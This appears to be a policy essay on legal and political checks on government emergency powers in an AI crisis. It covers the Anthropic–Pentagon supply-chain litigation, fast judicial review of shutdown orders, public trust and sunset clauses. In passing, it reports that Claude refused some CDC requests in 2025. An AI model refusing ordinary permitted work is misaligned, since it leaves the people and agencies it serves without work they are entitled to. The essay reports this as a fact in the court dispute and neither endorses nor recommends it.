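Famous cases may not be typical. *The Supreme Court During Crisis* (2005), by Lee Epstein, Daniel Ho, Gary King and Jeffrey Segal, examines all the Court's civil rights and liberties cases from 1941 to 2001, more than 3,000 in total. It records whether each decision favored the person claiming a right and whether the country was then at war or in another international crisis. Because wartime cases may differ from peacetime ones in subject, and different justices hear them, the paper compares wartime decisions with peacetime decisions that were similar in such respects.

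War made the Court roughly ten percentage points less likely to side with the person claiming a right. Surprisingly, this effect appeared in cases unrelated to the war, such as ordinary criminal appeals, while there was no evidence of it in cases about the war itself.

They suggest that in war-related cases the justices stop balancing liberty against security and ask whether Congress and the president have followed the proper process. Jackson's opinion in the steel case fits this well. But the result doesn't mean the Court is bold in reviewing security measures. There were few war-related cases, so the study could have missed a real effect, and justices who always defer on military questions would show no change when a war began. In an AI emergency, a less obvious risk is that people whose cases have nothing to do with AI might fare worse in court while the country is afraid.

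### Tariffs, troops and the Alien Enemies Act

Recent American rulings also depend mostly on what Congress authorized. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not let a president impose tariffs. It held that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them. It did not examine whether the emergencies Trump had declared, over drug trafficking and trade deficits, were real. Importers had paid more than $100 billion in Trump's tariffs by the time of the ruling.

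The Court took a similar approach in December 2025, when it refused to let Trump send National Guard troops into the Chicago area while a lawsuit continued. The statute applies when the president cannot execute the laws with "the regular forces". The majority thought that phrase probably meant the military, so the government first had to show that it could lawfully use the military to enforce the law in Illinois. In Oregon, Judge Karin Immergut went further and examined the facts. She found that protests in Portland had been small in the days before Trump called up the Guard, and that his decision was "simply untethered to the facts". Appeals judges had been more deferential in June 2025, when they let him keep control of Guard troops in Los Angeles.

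The Alien Enemies Act of 1798 lets a president detain and deport citizens of a hostile nation during a declared war, an invasion or a "predatory incursion". In March 2025 Trump applied it to alleged members of a Venezuelan gang. A judge in Washington ordered the government to turn back the planes carrying them, but the planes went on to El Salvador, which imprisoned the men. The flights showed that a quick ruling does little good if officials ignore it and the harm is hard to reverse. The Supreme Court ruled in April that people facing removal under the act must get notice and a chance to go to court. In May it ruled that 24 hours' notice was not enough when it came with no explanation of how to object. In September an appeals panel ruled that there had been no invasion or predatory incursion, but the full appeals court then agreed to rehear the case.

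### Anthropic against the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the longest court fight so far over a security claim about AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labeled the company a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged one label before a federal district judge in San Francisco. It challenged the other in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, because disputes under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 go directly to that court.

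Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, blocked the label challenged in her court on March 26, 17 days after Anthropic sued. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other label. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during an active war. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimates its lost business in the billions of dollars.

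The final rulings also went opposite ways. On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| Question | Judge Lin, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
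| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No. It cannot reach Claude inside military systems, and the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than other opaque models | Yes. It builds restrictions into Claude, and these had stopped the model from doing tasks for government users |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential |
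| Was a hearing afterwards enough? | No. The government showed no urgency that justified skipping an earlier one | Yes. Anthropic got prompt notice and a fair chance to object |

The courts differed partly because they applied different statutes. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition of risk in the statute she applied. The courts also treated the evidence differently. In 2025 Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. Lin found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The appeals court apparently counted the same refusals in the Pentagon's favor.

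Lin accepted that she owed the government deference on national security, then compared what officials claimed with what they had done. Their whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. Hegseth's earlier threat to use the Defense Production Act was inconsistent with the label. Just after imposing the label, the Pentagon was still negotiating with the company and told it "we are very close here". People do not usually negotiate this way with a suspected saboteur, and a judge can recognize that without understanding machine learning.

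The majority's best argument concerned future versions of Claude. Anthropic cannot switch off a copy that the Pentagon already has, but it trains each new version, and the military will eventually want a newer one. Judge Gregory Katsas reasonably worried that a model might shut down unexpectedly in the middle of an operation. However, Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) points out that all such models can behave unpredictably. That left the government relying on its distrust of one company. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), two of the three judges suggested at the May hearing that unpredictability and distrust were enough.

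The ruling is weakest on whether the Pentagon had milder options. The 2018 act requires a written finding that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". The majority let Hegseth make "a clean break" without the delay and expense of examining how each contractor used Claude. Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that the law targets sabotage and deception and does not cover a supplier that openly enforces its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Her reading seems better, since the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else and to tell its contractors which software to use on its projects.

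Going to court helped Anthropic even where it lost, because officials who have to defend an order before a judge must at least decide what it covers. Hegseth had barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Under questioning in San Francisco, the government's lawyers said contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

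On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

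### How far courts should defer

The case for judicial deference is that officials see intelligence that judges don't, and that voters can punish a president for a disaster but not a judge. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when the supplier of a critical tool reserves control over its use. He still agrees with her that the government cannot end judicial review just by invoking national security.

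Nearly 150 former judges told the D.C. Circuit that the Anthropic case did not merit judicial deference, according to *Ex-Judges Say Anthropic Case Doesn't Merit Court Deference* (Foretek, 2026). They were not asking courts to take over military decisions. *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* (Tuli, 2026) argues that courts should defer to genuine security judgments but not to pretexts.

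The historical cases support judicial review, but less strongly than they first appear to. Courts came to regret deferring to the government in *Korematsu* and *Liversidge*, and it is hard to name a ruling against an emergency measure that led to a disaster; the steel decision did not. But judges have mostly ruled against governments when the danger was moderate or already over, so nobody can tell from these cases what would happen if a court cancelled a correct order at the height of a crisis.

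A sensible division would leave forecasts to officials and have judges check nearly everything else. A court should accept a reasonable estimate that a model might spread within hours, but it should check whether the statute covers the order, whether the event officials describe took place, and whether a narrower measure would work. Courts should also defer less as time passes. On the first day officials may have only a phone call and some strange logs, but if they still can't produce evidence after two weeks, they probably don't have much.

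### Fast review of an AI order

Anthropic waited 200 days for the D.C. Circuit's ruling, even on an expedited schedule. An acute AI emergency could be over long before then, so an emergency law needs its own, faster procedure for judicial review.

Under American surveillance law, the attorney general can approve the wiretapping of a suspected foreign agent without a warrant in an emergency, but must apply to a special court within seven days or stop. The government must seek this review itself, without waiting for a challenge from the target, who doesn't know about the wiretap. An AI law could work the same way. A shutdown order would take effect at once. Within a day, officials would give the court a written statement of the facts, the legal basis and the scope of the order, and within three days a judge would hear both sides. The order would lapse on the seventh day unless the judge had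 found it lawful. If the judge needed more time, one short extension would be safer than letting the order lapse before a ruling and a dangerous model restart.

Much of the hearing would have to be closed. Closed hearings are risky when the judge hears only the government, as the surveillance court usually does. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the department's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to the Trump campaign. Britain appoints special advocates for closed hearings, security-cleared lawyers who see the secret evidence and argue against the government. They generally cannot discuss that evidence with the person they represent, so since 2009 British courts have required the government to tell people under the strictest terrorism controls enough of the case against them to answer it. An AI developer would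 often need less protection than a terrorism suspect, since much of the secret evidence would come from its own logs. Officials could clear a few of its engineers and lawyers in advance.

Judges would also need independent technical help. In April the D.C. Circuit asked the parties whether, and how, Anthropic could affect its models after delivery, according to the law firm Jones Walker, and then had to work out the answer from their briefs. A neutral engineer with access to the system could probably have answered within days. Federal judges can already appoint their own experts, but security clearances take months, so the court would need a list of cleared experts before any emergency. Independent experts will be hard to find because most people who understand frontier models work for a developer, used to, or hope to. The court could at least require advisers to disclose such ties and use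 two from different backgrounds.

The law should state plainly that the court can suspend or narrow an order. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* reports that the government argued the D.C. Circuit had no power to suspend the label, because the 2018 act did not expressly grant that power. Congress could also require a written ruling on any order that lasted more than a few days, even if officials had since withdrawn it. Otherwise the government could lift each order just before a judge ruled on it, and companies would never find out whether it had been legal.

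## Public trust and compliance when the threat cannot be seen

How much public trust an emergency order needs depends largely on how many people have to carry it out. A court can decide whether a company has to obey an order, but it can do much less about a million people who ignore one.

A handful of people can shut down a model that runs only on computers its developer controls. In June 2026 Anthropic carried out the government's order within hours, without needing its customers to agree. An open model is harder to shut down because its developer has published the weights, so anyone may have a copy. Officials could order websites to remove the download, but existing copies would keep working until their owners deleted them. If 200,000 people had downloaded a dangerous model and 99 percent of them obeyed an order to delete it, 2,000 copies would remain, any one of which would be enough for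 an attacker.

Other measures fall in between. Rationing computing power would require the cooperation of everyone who owns a large data center, including owners in countries where an American order has no force, so Washington would have to persuade their governments. Limits on internet use would affect nearly everybody. Partial compliance still helps with some measures. If 80 percent of people install an urgent security update, an AI system that is breaking into computers has far fewer targets. Public trust could therefore help a great deal with security updates, but no realistic amount of it would make it possible to recall an open model.

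### Penalties and fair procedures

One theory is that people obey because they fear punishment. The economist Gary Becker gave the theory its standard form in 1968, arguing that people compare what they gain by breaking a rule with the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. The threat of punishment works well on companies, which have known addresses and a lot to lose. Anthropic, for example, obeyed the June order, which threatened criminal penalties. The threat works badly on people at home. If the fine for keeping a banned model is $10,000 and the police catch one owner in a thousand, the expected penalty is $10.

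For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago about how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding and littering, and interviewed about half of them again a year later. People who thought the authorities had a right to be obeyed broke fewer laws, and this belief mattered more than how likely they thought they were to get caught. Their view of the authorities depended heavily on whether the police and courts had treated them fairly, even when the outcome went against them. Researchers call this kind of fairness procedural justice, which includes giving people a chance to speak, applying rules neutrally, treating them with respect and explaining decisions honestly.

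Tyler relied on self-reports, and law-abiding people may simply think better of the police. Experiments have produced mixed results. In Australia, police at randomly chosen roadside breath tests followed a script that explained the test and asked for drivers' views, and those drivers thought better of the police afterward. When researchers repeated the experiment in Scotland, drivers who got the fairer treatment were less satisfied. Officials therefore can't count on a script to produce trust. Tyler's theory still explains why most people obey rules that nobody enforces better than Becker's does.

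### Trust and obedience in the pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic was the largest test so far of whether people comply with emergency measures when they cannot see the threat. Governments asked hundreds of millions of people to stay at home, and the police could check only a small fraction of them.

Bargain and Aminjonov (2020), in *Trust and Compliance to Public Health Policies in Times of COVID-19*, compared 233 regions in 19 European countries, using Google's data on people's movements and an earlier survey of trust in politicians. Until the lockdowns of mid-March 2020, movement was similar in high-trust and low-trust regions. Afterwards, people in high-trust regions cut their visits to shops and places of recreation by more. A region one standard deviation higher in trust, or about a quarter above the average, had 1.8 to 2.6 percent fewer of these visits. The gap grew as the rules got stricter,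 but there was no visible gap in trips for food and medicine, which most governments still allowed.

This design is better than a simple comparison because the regions behaved alike until the rules changed. But the effect is small, and the design doesn't prove that trust caused it. High-trust regions may have had more office workers who could work from home, and the only regional characteristics the paper adjusts for are unemployment and population density.

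In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) compared infection rates across 177 countries and territories over the first 21 months of the pandemic. After adjusting for factors such as income, altitude and season, they found fewer infections where people trusted the government and fewer still where people trusted one another. If the relationship were causal, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country might have prevented 12.9 percent of the world's infections, and raising trust between people to at least Denmark's level might have prevented 40.3 percent. Pandemic preparedness scores, which rated things like laboratories and emergency plans, did not predict infection rates.

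This claim is conditional because the study compares whole countries and its design cannot establish causes. The surveys of trust ran from 2017 to 2021, so in some places a good response may have raised trust. Bollyky and colleagues also found that higher trust was associated with higher vaccination rates, but they did not report a similar link with reduced movement, which does not fit well with the European result.

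Some studies, however, linked higher trust to smaller reductions in movement. According to *Coronagraben in Switzerland*, movement fell seven percentage points less in cantons where people trusted one another more, perhaps because they expected strangers to be careful. *Ask not what your country can do for you* (2023) found that Europeans who had become less trusting because of the 2008 financial crisis cut their movement more at first.

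These exceptions may be the most relevant results for AI. People who distrusted their governments could still see crowded hospitals or hear from a sick relative, and they protected themselves. Fear of a visible danger can partly replace trust in officials, but people would not be able to see the theft of a model's weights.

### The early rise in support

Governments usually gain support at the start of a crisis. *The effect of COVID‐19 lockdowns on political support* (Bol, Giani and colleagues, 2020) used a survey that happened to be running in Western Europe in March 2020. In the seven countries that began a national lockdown during the survey, the study compared people who answered just before the lockdown with similar people who answered just after. Support for the party of the prime minister or president was about four percentage points higher after the lockdown began. Trust in government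 and satisfaction with democracy each rose by about 3 percent of the scale. Closing schools or workplaces had no such effect. The researchers concluded that people were rewarding governments for a hard decision they thought necessary, although a few days was too short to show whether the decision had worked.

The gains did not last. Weinberg (2022), in *Trust, Governance, and the Covid‐19 Pandemic*, surveyed the same British people in April 2020 and December 2021. Their trust in politicians fell by 13 percent on average, and by 19 percent among those who had Prime Minister Boris Johnson in mind. Between the two surveys, senior officials had broken their own lockdown rules. People who had lost more trust were less likely to wear a mask whenever the law required it, though some may have lost trust because they hated the masks. In Germany, the share of people who found the government's information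 credible fluctuated but declined overall across 36 rounds of surveys over two years, according to *Autonomous and policy-induced behavior change during the COVID-19 pandemic*.

*Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* describes a German experiment in which acceptance of a lockdown fell mainly as its duration increased, and depended little on how extensive it was. If the same holds in an AI crisis, people would tolerate a strict limit on internet use for three days more readily than a mild one for three months.

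Support can also split along party lines. In the United States, phone location data showed that people in Republican areas reduced their movement less than people in Democratic areas. *Trust and the Coronavirus Pandemic*, an early review of the research, describes an American study in which trust between neighbors could be associated with lower compliance if most people in the county opposed the rules. In Britain, however, trust in the government fell by 16 percent among both Conservative voters, whose party was in power, and opposition voters.

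### Iraq's weapons and the year 2000 problem

Governments have asked the public to believe in hidden dangers before. In 2002 and 2003, the American and British governments justified invading Iraq by saying Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Most officials probably believed this. But a classified American assessment from October 2002 recorded serious disagreements, including the State Department's doubts that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons program. The version published that month left out many of these disagreements. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell described mobile weapons laboratories to the United Nations Security Council. That claim came mainly from an Iraqi defector in Germany whom the CIA had not been able to question directly. UN inspectors had been back in Iraq since November and had found no stockpiles by the time the invasion began in March. An American-led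 search later concluded that there were none.

The damage to public trust lasted into later crises. In August 2013, after a chemical attack near Damascus, Prime Minister David Cameron asked the British Parliament to support, in principle, military action against Syria. He admitted that Iraq had "well and truly poisoned" public opinion, and he lost the vote 285 to 272. Members had other doubts about the plan, but the attack was real, and a few weeks later UN inspectors confirmed the use of the nerve agent sarin.

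The year 2000 problem arose because many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. The US Commerce Department estimated that Americans spent about $100 billion on repairs. When January 1 passed quietly, many people decided that the experts had invented the danger, although it was at least partly real. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results in screening for Down's syndrome.

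It is unclear how much of the Y2K spending was necessary. Italy and Russia prepared much less and also had few failures. They may have depended less on old software and benefited from repairs that others had paid for, but the economist John Quiggin argued that much of the work in richer countries was a waste.

The evidence for the year 2000 problem was much easier to check than the evidence about Iraq. Engineers could set a computer's clock forward and watch what happened, and thousands of organizations did so without relying on the government. American regulators required public companies to tell shareholders how prepared they were. A 1998 law gave companies some protection from lawsuits over what they disclosed, which encouraged them to share information about faults. The testing and disclosure helped get the repairs done, but people still remembered the episode as a false alarm.

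If a government shuts down a dangerous AI system in time, the public sees no disaster, which is also what it would see if the shutdown had been needless. People can tell the two cases apart only if someone has recorded what the system was doing and lets others examine the record.

### What Americans think about AI risk

Most Americans worry that AI could be dangerous. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll of 2,140 adults that same month, found that 64 percent held that view, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans.

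Support for a pause depends heavily on the question:

- More than two-thirds of likely voters backed a proposal to pause AI development until guardrails were in place and to ban superintelligence, in a poll reported by Common Dreams, a progressive news site.
- In a Politico poll, 48 percent wanted to suspend development to reduce the risks, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Anket*, a Turkish news agency's report.
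- Only 30 percent chose stopping until safety could be evaluated when Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options, while 47 percent chose slowing down.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports in its headline that the public favors slowing AI development without stopping it. Most people probably want AI companies to be more careful but have no settled view on a halt. None of these questions covered whether people would give up a service they use or obey an order that disadvantaged them.

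Officials would also start with little trust. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 67 percent of adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI and 39 percent trusted neither party to handle it well. An emergency declaration from Trump might be more believable because he had resisted calls to slow AI down. But many of the people who already distrust him on AI might suspect another motive.

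AI companies would struggle to convince the public that a threat it cannot see is real. They warn that their products could be catastrophic while selling them, so a listener can reasonably wonder whether the warning is partly meant to advertise how powerful the product is, or to win rules that would burden smaller competitors. In a Quinnipiac University poll, only 24 percent of adults said they had a lot of or some trust in the leaders of AI companies. Gallup (2026) found that 27 percent trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent a year earlier.

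A company's warning is easier to believe when acting on it costs the company money. People have a reason to take the danger seriously if a developer withdraws its own best-selling model, but almost no reason if it announces that a rival's model is dangerous.

### Evidence that is dangerous to publish

Publishing evidence of the threat can earn public trust, but in an AI emergency some of that evidence could help attackers. A working attack on a power company's software proves that the threat is real, but anyone who reads it can use it. The same is true of a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, or details of the encryption weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic found.

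Much of the other evidence is safe to release. The dates, the kinds of systems affected and the order of events usually give an attacker little help, and outsiders can check them for mistakes. Officials should also state how confident they are and who disagrees, which the published assessment of Iraq's weapons mostly failed to do. In experiments by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020), giving a numerical range instead of a single figure reduced trust only slightly, which may reassure officials who fear that people will ignore them if they admit doubt.

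Honesty about a measure's drawbacks can still reduce compliance. Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2021) showed Americans and Danes different descriptions of a vaccine. Describing its drawbacks openly made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust without making people more willing to take the vaccine. If vagueness did increase compliance slightly, a government that expected only one emergency might accept a small loss of trust in exchange, but AI emergencies are likely to recur.

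Independent reviewers can examine whatever has to stay secret. They should include people with a reason to find fault, such as technical advisers to the opposition party and testers from an allied country. The reviewers should be free to publish their conclusions and any dissent. They should also say what they were not allowed to see, as the reviewers of the July 2026 OpenAI incident did. Foreign testers would help most with measures that need other governments' cooperation. If British and Japanese laboratories could each reproduce a model's dangerous behavior in a secure facility, their governments would not have to take Washington's word for it.

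Who announces the findings probably matters too. *Trust in Institutions, Not in Political Leaders, Determines Compliance* bases the conclusion in its title on a survey that asked people in many countries about their behavior in the pandemic. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, found that Americans would rather have scientific bodies and regulators than AI companies decide how advanced AI develops. A public testing institute would therefore be a better messenger than a president or a chief executive, provided it was free to contradict them.

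Officials can also commit to evidence before they release it. They would run the secret file through a standard mathematical function that turns it into a short string of characters, called a hash, and publish only the hash. Nobody can work out the contents of a long file from its hash, but changing even one letter of the file produces a different hash. When officials release the file after the danger has passed, anyone can check that they haven't rewritten it. A hash can't show that the evidence was true or complete, so this works best when the file contains a prediction. For example, before ordering a search for a stolen model, officials could record which networks they expected to find it on. If the model turned up there, people would have a good reason to believe the next warning. If it didn't, officials could not claim to have predicted something else.

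## Time limits, renewal votes and sunset clauses

People tolerate a strict emergency measure more readily when it is short. A legislature can set an end date in three places. It can make the declaration of emergency expire, which ends every power that depends on it. It can put a time limit on each order, such as an order to shut down one model. It can also add a sunset clause to the law that created the powers, so that the law expires unless legislators renew it.

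A time limit in one law does little if officials can keep the same powers under another. In August 2001, President George W. Bush declared a national emergency to keep American export controls in force, three days before the law authorizing them expired. Presidents renewed that emergency every year until Congress passed a new export control law in 2018.

### What happens if nobody votes

The length of an emergency period often matters less than the default rule, which determines what happens if the legislature does nothing. Suppose that in a 100-seat legislature 45 members want an emergency to continue, 45 want it to end, and 10 would rather not vote. Neither side has a majority, so the emergency continues if a majority is needed to end it and lapses if a majority is needed to renew it.

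Legislators often prefer not to vote on an emergency because they have other business and risk blame whichever way they vote. A one-year limit that only the legislature can extend may therefore restrain a president more than a 30-day limit that he can extend himself.

### The National Emergencies Act

In the early 1970s, a Senate committee set out to study how to end the national emergency that President Truman had declared in 1950, during the Korean War. It discovered that three others were also still in force, over a banking crisis, a postal strike, and currency and trade problems. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which works as follows:

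1. The president declares an emergency and names the statutes he intends to use.
2. The emergency ends after a year unless, in the 90 days before the anniversary, he publishes a notice that it will continue.
3. At least every six months, each house of Congress "shall meet to consider a vote" on ending it.
4. Under the original act, Congress could end an emergency at any time by a concurrent resolution, which needs a majority in each house and which the president cannot veto.

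The Supreme Court undid the fourth rule in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had stayed in the United States after his student visa expired in 1972. An immigration judge suspended his deportation because it would cause extreme hardship, but the House of Representatives, acting alone, overrode the judge by resolution, as immigration law then allowed. The Court ruled that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a bill through both houses and presenting it to the president. Two weeks later, the justices applied the same requirement to vetoes by both houses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026).

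In 1985 Congress therefore replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Under the original act, 218 representatives and 51 senators could end an emergency if every member voted. Overriding a veto takes 290 representatives and 67 senators, so a president with the support of 34 senators can keep an emergency going. Senator Charles Mathias, who sponsored the change, argued that a disagreement between Congress and the president would produce an impasse under either rule. But the emergency now continues during such an impasse, whereas the original rule would have ended it.

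The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) counts, up to February 2025, 16 resolutions to end an emergency. Only one became law, and it ended the COVID-19 emergency in 2023, about a month before President Biden planned to end it. In 2019 both houses voted twice to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border. He vetoed both resolutions, and Congress failed to override either veto.

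Congress has skipped most of the six-month reviews. A Senate committee held two in 1980, on the emergency over Iran, and the Congressional Research Service found no public record of another until a member introduced a resolution in 2005. Congress can also suspend the act's deadlines, because they are only rules for its own proceedings. In March 2025 a member introduced a resolution to end the emergency behind Trump's tariffs on Canada. A committee normally has 15 calendar days to report such a resolution, but the House majority voted not to count the remaining days of that year's session as calendar days. The House passed the resolution in February 2026 with 219 votes, and it went to a Senate committee (FastDemocracy's *Relating to a national emergency by the President on February 1, 2025*).

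### Bills to reverse the American default

Congress can't easily restore its old veto, but it can get much the same result by making emergencies expire unless it approves them. *Chadha* doesn't prevent this, because the emergency would end under a law that a president had already signed. Congress would have to pass a new law to continue the emergency, and a president who wanted it to continue would willingly sign.

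*Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of "National Emergencies"* (Aftergood, 2019) describes an early version of the ARTICLE ONE Act, under which an emergency would expire after 30 days unless Congress approved it. Later bills would also require Congress to approve each yearly renewal. They include Senator Paul's 2024 bill (Office of Senator Paul, 2024), a House committee's substitute text from the same year, and Representative Roy's June 2026 version of the ARTICLE ONE Act (Office of Representative Roy, 2026). Paul and Roy are Republicans, but the idea also has Democratic support. None of these bills has become law.

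The 2019 bill exempted emergencies declared under the main economic sanctions law, which are the most common type. If a new version kept that exemption, a president could still use sanctions powers against foreign users of an AI model without asking Congress to approve the emergency.

### The seven-day and 30-day limits in Britain

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 already makes emergency powers lapse by default. Ministers can make emergency regulations if an emergency has begun or is about to begin and existing law would be too slow or too weak. They must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as they reasonably can, and if Parliament is in recess, it must return within five days. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days even with approval. Parliament can amend or cancel them before then.

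Ministers may make new regulations when the old ones expire, but each set needs another vote. A British government usually controls a majority in the House of Commons, so it can expect to win there. The House of Lords, where the government often lacks a majority, may be the stronger check.

No government had used these powers before the pandemic, and during it ministers chose to rely on public health law instead, which let them wait longer before a vote. Strict time limits may push officials toward a statute with looser ones. A law on AI shutdowns should therefore require officials to use it in place of older powers, such as those used in the export control letter of June 2026.

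### Ackerman's rising majorities

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written after the September 11 attacks, Bruce Ackerman proposed requiring larger legislative majorities the longer an emergency lasts. The executive could act alone for about a week. A simple majority of the legislature could then approve the emergency for two months. The next two months would need 60 percent, the two after that 70 percent, and every later renewal 80 percent.

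In a 100-seat legislature where the government holds 55 seats and everyone votes, an emergency that began on January 1 would go like this:

| Date of vote | Votes needed | Opposition votes the government must win | Members who can end the emergency by voting no |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 8 | 51 | 0 | 50 |
| March 8 | 60 | 5 | 41 |
| May 8 | 70 | 15 | 31 |
| July 8 and every two months after | 80 | 25 | 21 |

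The government can win the first vote with its own members. By July it needs more than half of the opposition, who will probably agree only if the danger is obvious. Ackerman also expected the later votes to restrain the government from the beginning, because a president who abuses the powers in January will have trouble winning over opponents in March. Under a milder version in South Africa's constitution, a state of emergency lasts up to 21 days, a majority of the National Assembly can extend it once for up to three months, and further extensions need 60 percent.

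The danger is that 21 members could end emergency powers during a real emergency, or demand something unrelated in exchange for their votes. In October 2026, Ukraine's parliament renewed martial law with 293 votes, or 65 percent of its 450 seats. That wartime renewal would have failed under Ackerman's later thresholds. But many of those seats are vacant, and the same vote might have passed if the rule counted only members who voted. Anyone adopting the scheme would have to decide in advance whether to count all seats or only votes cast.

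Requiring a larger majority for each renewal also gives no protection if the government removes its opponents from parliament, as the unanimous renewals of Germany's Enabling Act showed. In the United States, each house of Congress could also weaken the requirement by changing its own voting rules.

### The Defense Production Act, 1950 to 2026

The Defense Production Act has had a sunset clause since 1950, and the clause worked well the first time. In 1953, as the Korean War was ending, Congress let four of the act's seven titles expire, so opponents did not have to win a vote to repeal them. The four titles covered requisitioning property, controlling wages and prices, settling labor disputes, and restricting consumer and real estate credit.

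Congress has kept renewing the other three titles. Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) counts at least 53 renewals and two recent lapses, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025. Since the second lapse, the extensions have been short:

| Extension passed in | New expiry date |
|---|---|
| August 2018 | September 30, 2025 |
| November 2025, after the lapse | January 30, 2026 |
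| December 2025 | September 30, 2026 |
| September 2026 | December 11, 2026 |

On December 5, 2026, most of the act was six days from expiring. A few provisions never expire, including those that let companies make joint plans under government supervision and protect them from liability for obeying an order. If the rest lapsed, the government could not use the act to demand AI developers' records or have its own orders filled first.

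The latest extension got little scrutiny. It is a single sentence in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), between provisions on a food aid program and on fees for regulating chemicals. It was part of a government funding bill that passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48. A member who wanted the act to lapse would have had to vote against funding the government.

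Frequent renewal has not kept the Defense Production Act to its original purpose. Congress widened the act's definition of national defense in 1994, 2003 and 2009. According to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026), the administration announced $42 million under the act for a gas pipeline. The announcement came in October, two weeks before the election, and the local congressman, a Republican in a close race, attended. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, calls the act a general-purpose tool that presidents of both parties use to subsidize favored industries. Companies usually object less to subsidies than to compulsion, so this record may exaggerate how easily Congress would renew a power to shut companies down.

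### Objections to expiry dates

The most common objection to sunset clauses is that renewal becomes routine, and the Defense Production Act supports it. If renewal is routine, a sunset clause limits a power little more than a permanent law would. It could even do harm if legislators accept a broader power because they think it is temporary. A legislature could make renewal less routine by requiring a separate bill each time and requiring officials to publish a list of every use of the power before the vote. Ackerman's proposal to require a larger majority for each successive renewal would also make it harder to renew a power out of habit.

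Another objection is that an expiry date gives a few people bargaining power. An American law that protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks was due to expire in September 2025. Senator Rand Paul blocked a ten-year renewal because he wanted new limits on how the federal cybersecurity agency deals with online speech. But bargaining can also improve a law. The House committee bill to extend the Defense Production Act to 2031 would also narrow some of the Act's powers, and the committee would have had less reason to write it without a deadline.

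The most serious objection to time limits is that a power may lapse just when officials need it. The cyber threat-sharing law and the Defense Production Act both lapsed in autumn 2025. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the threat-sharing law too now runs only to December 11, 2026, and that banks and utilities want it extended through 2035. If an AI-driven attack hit the power grid on December 12, both laws could already have expired.

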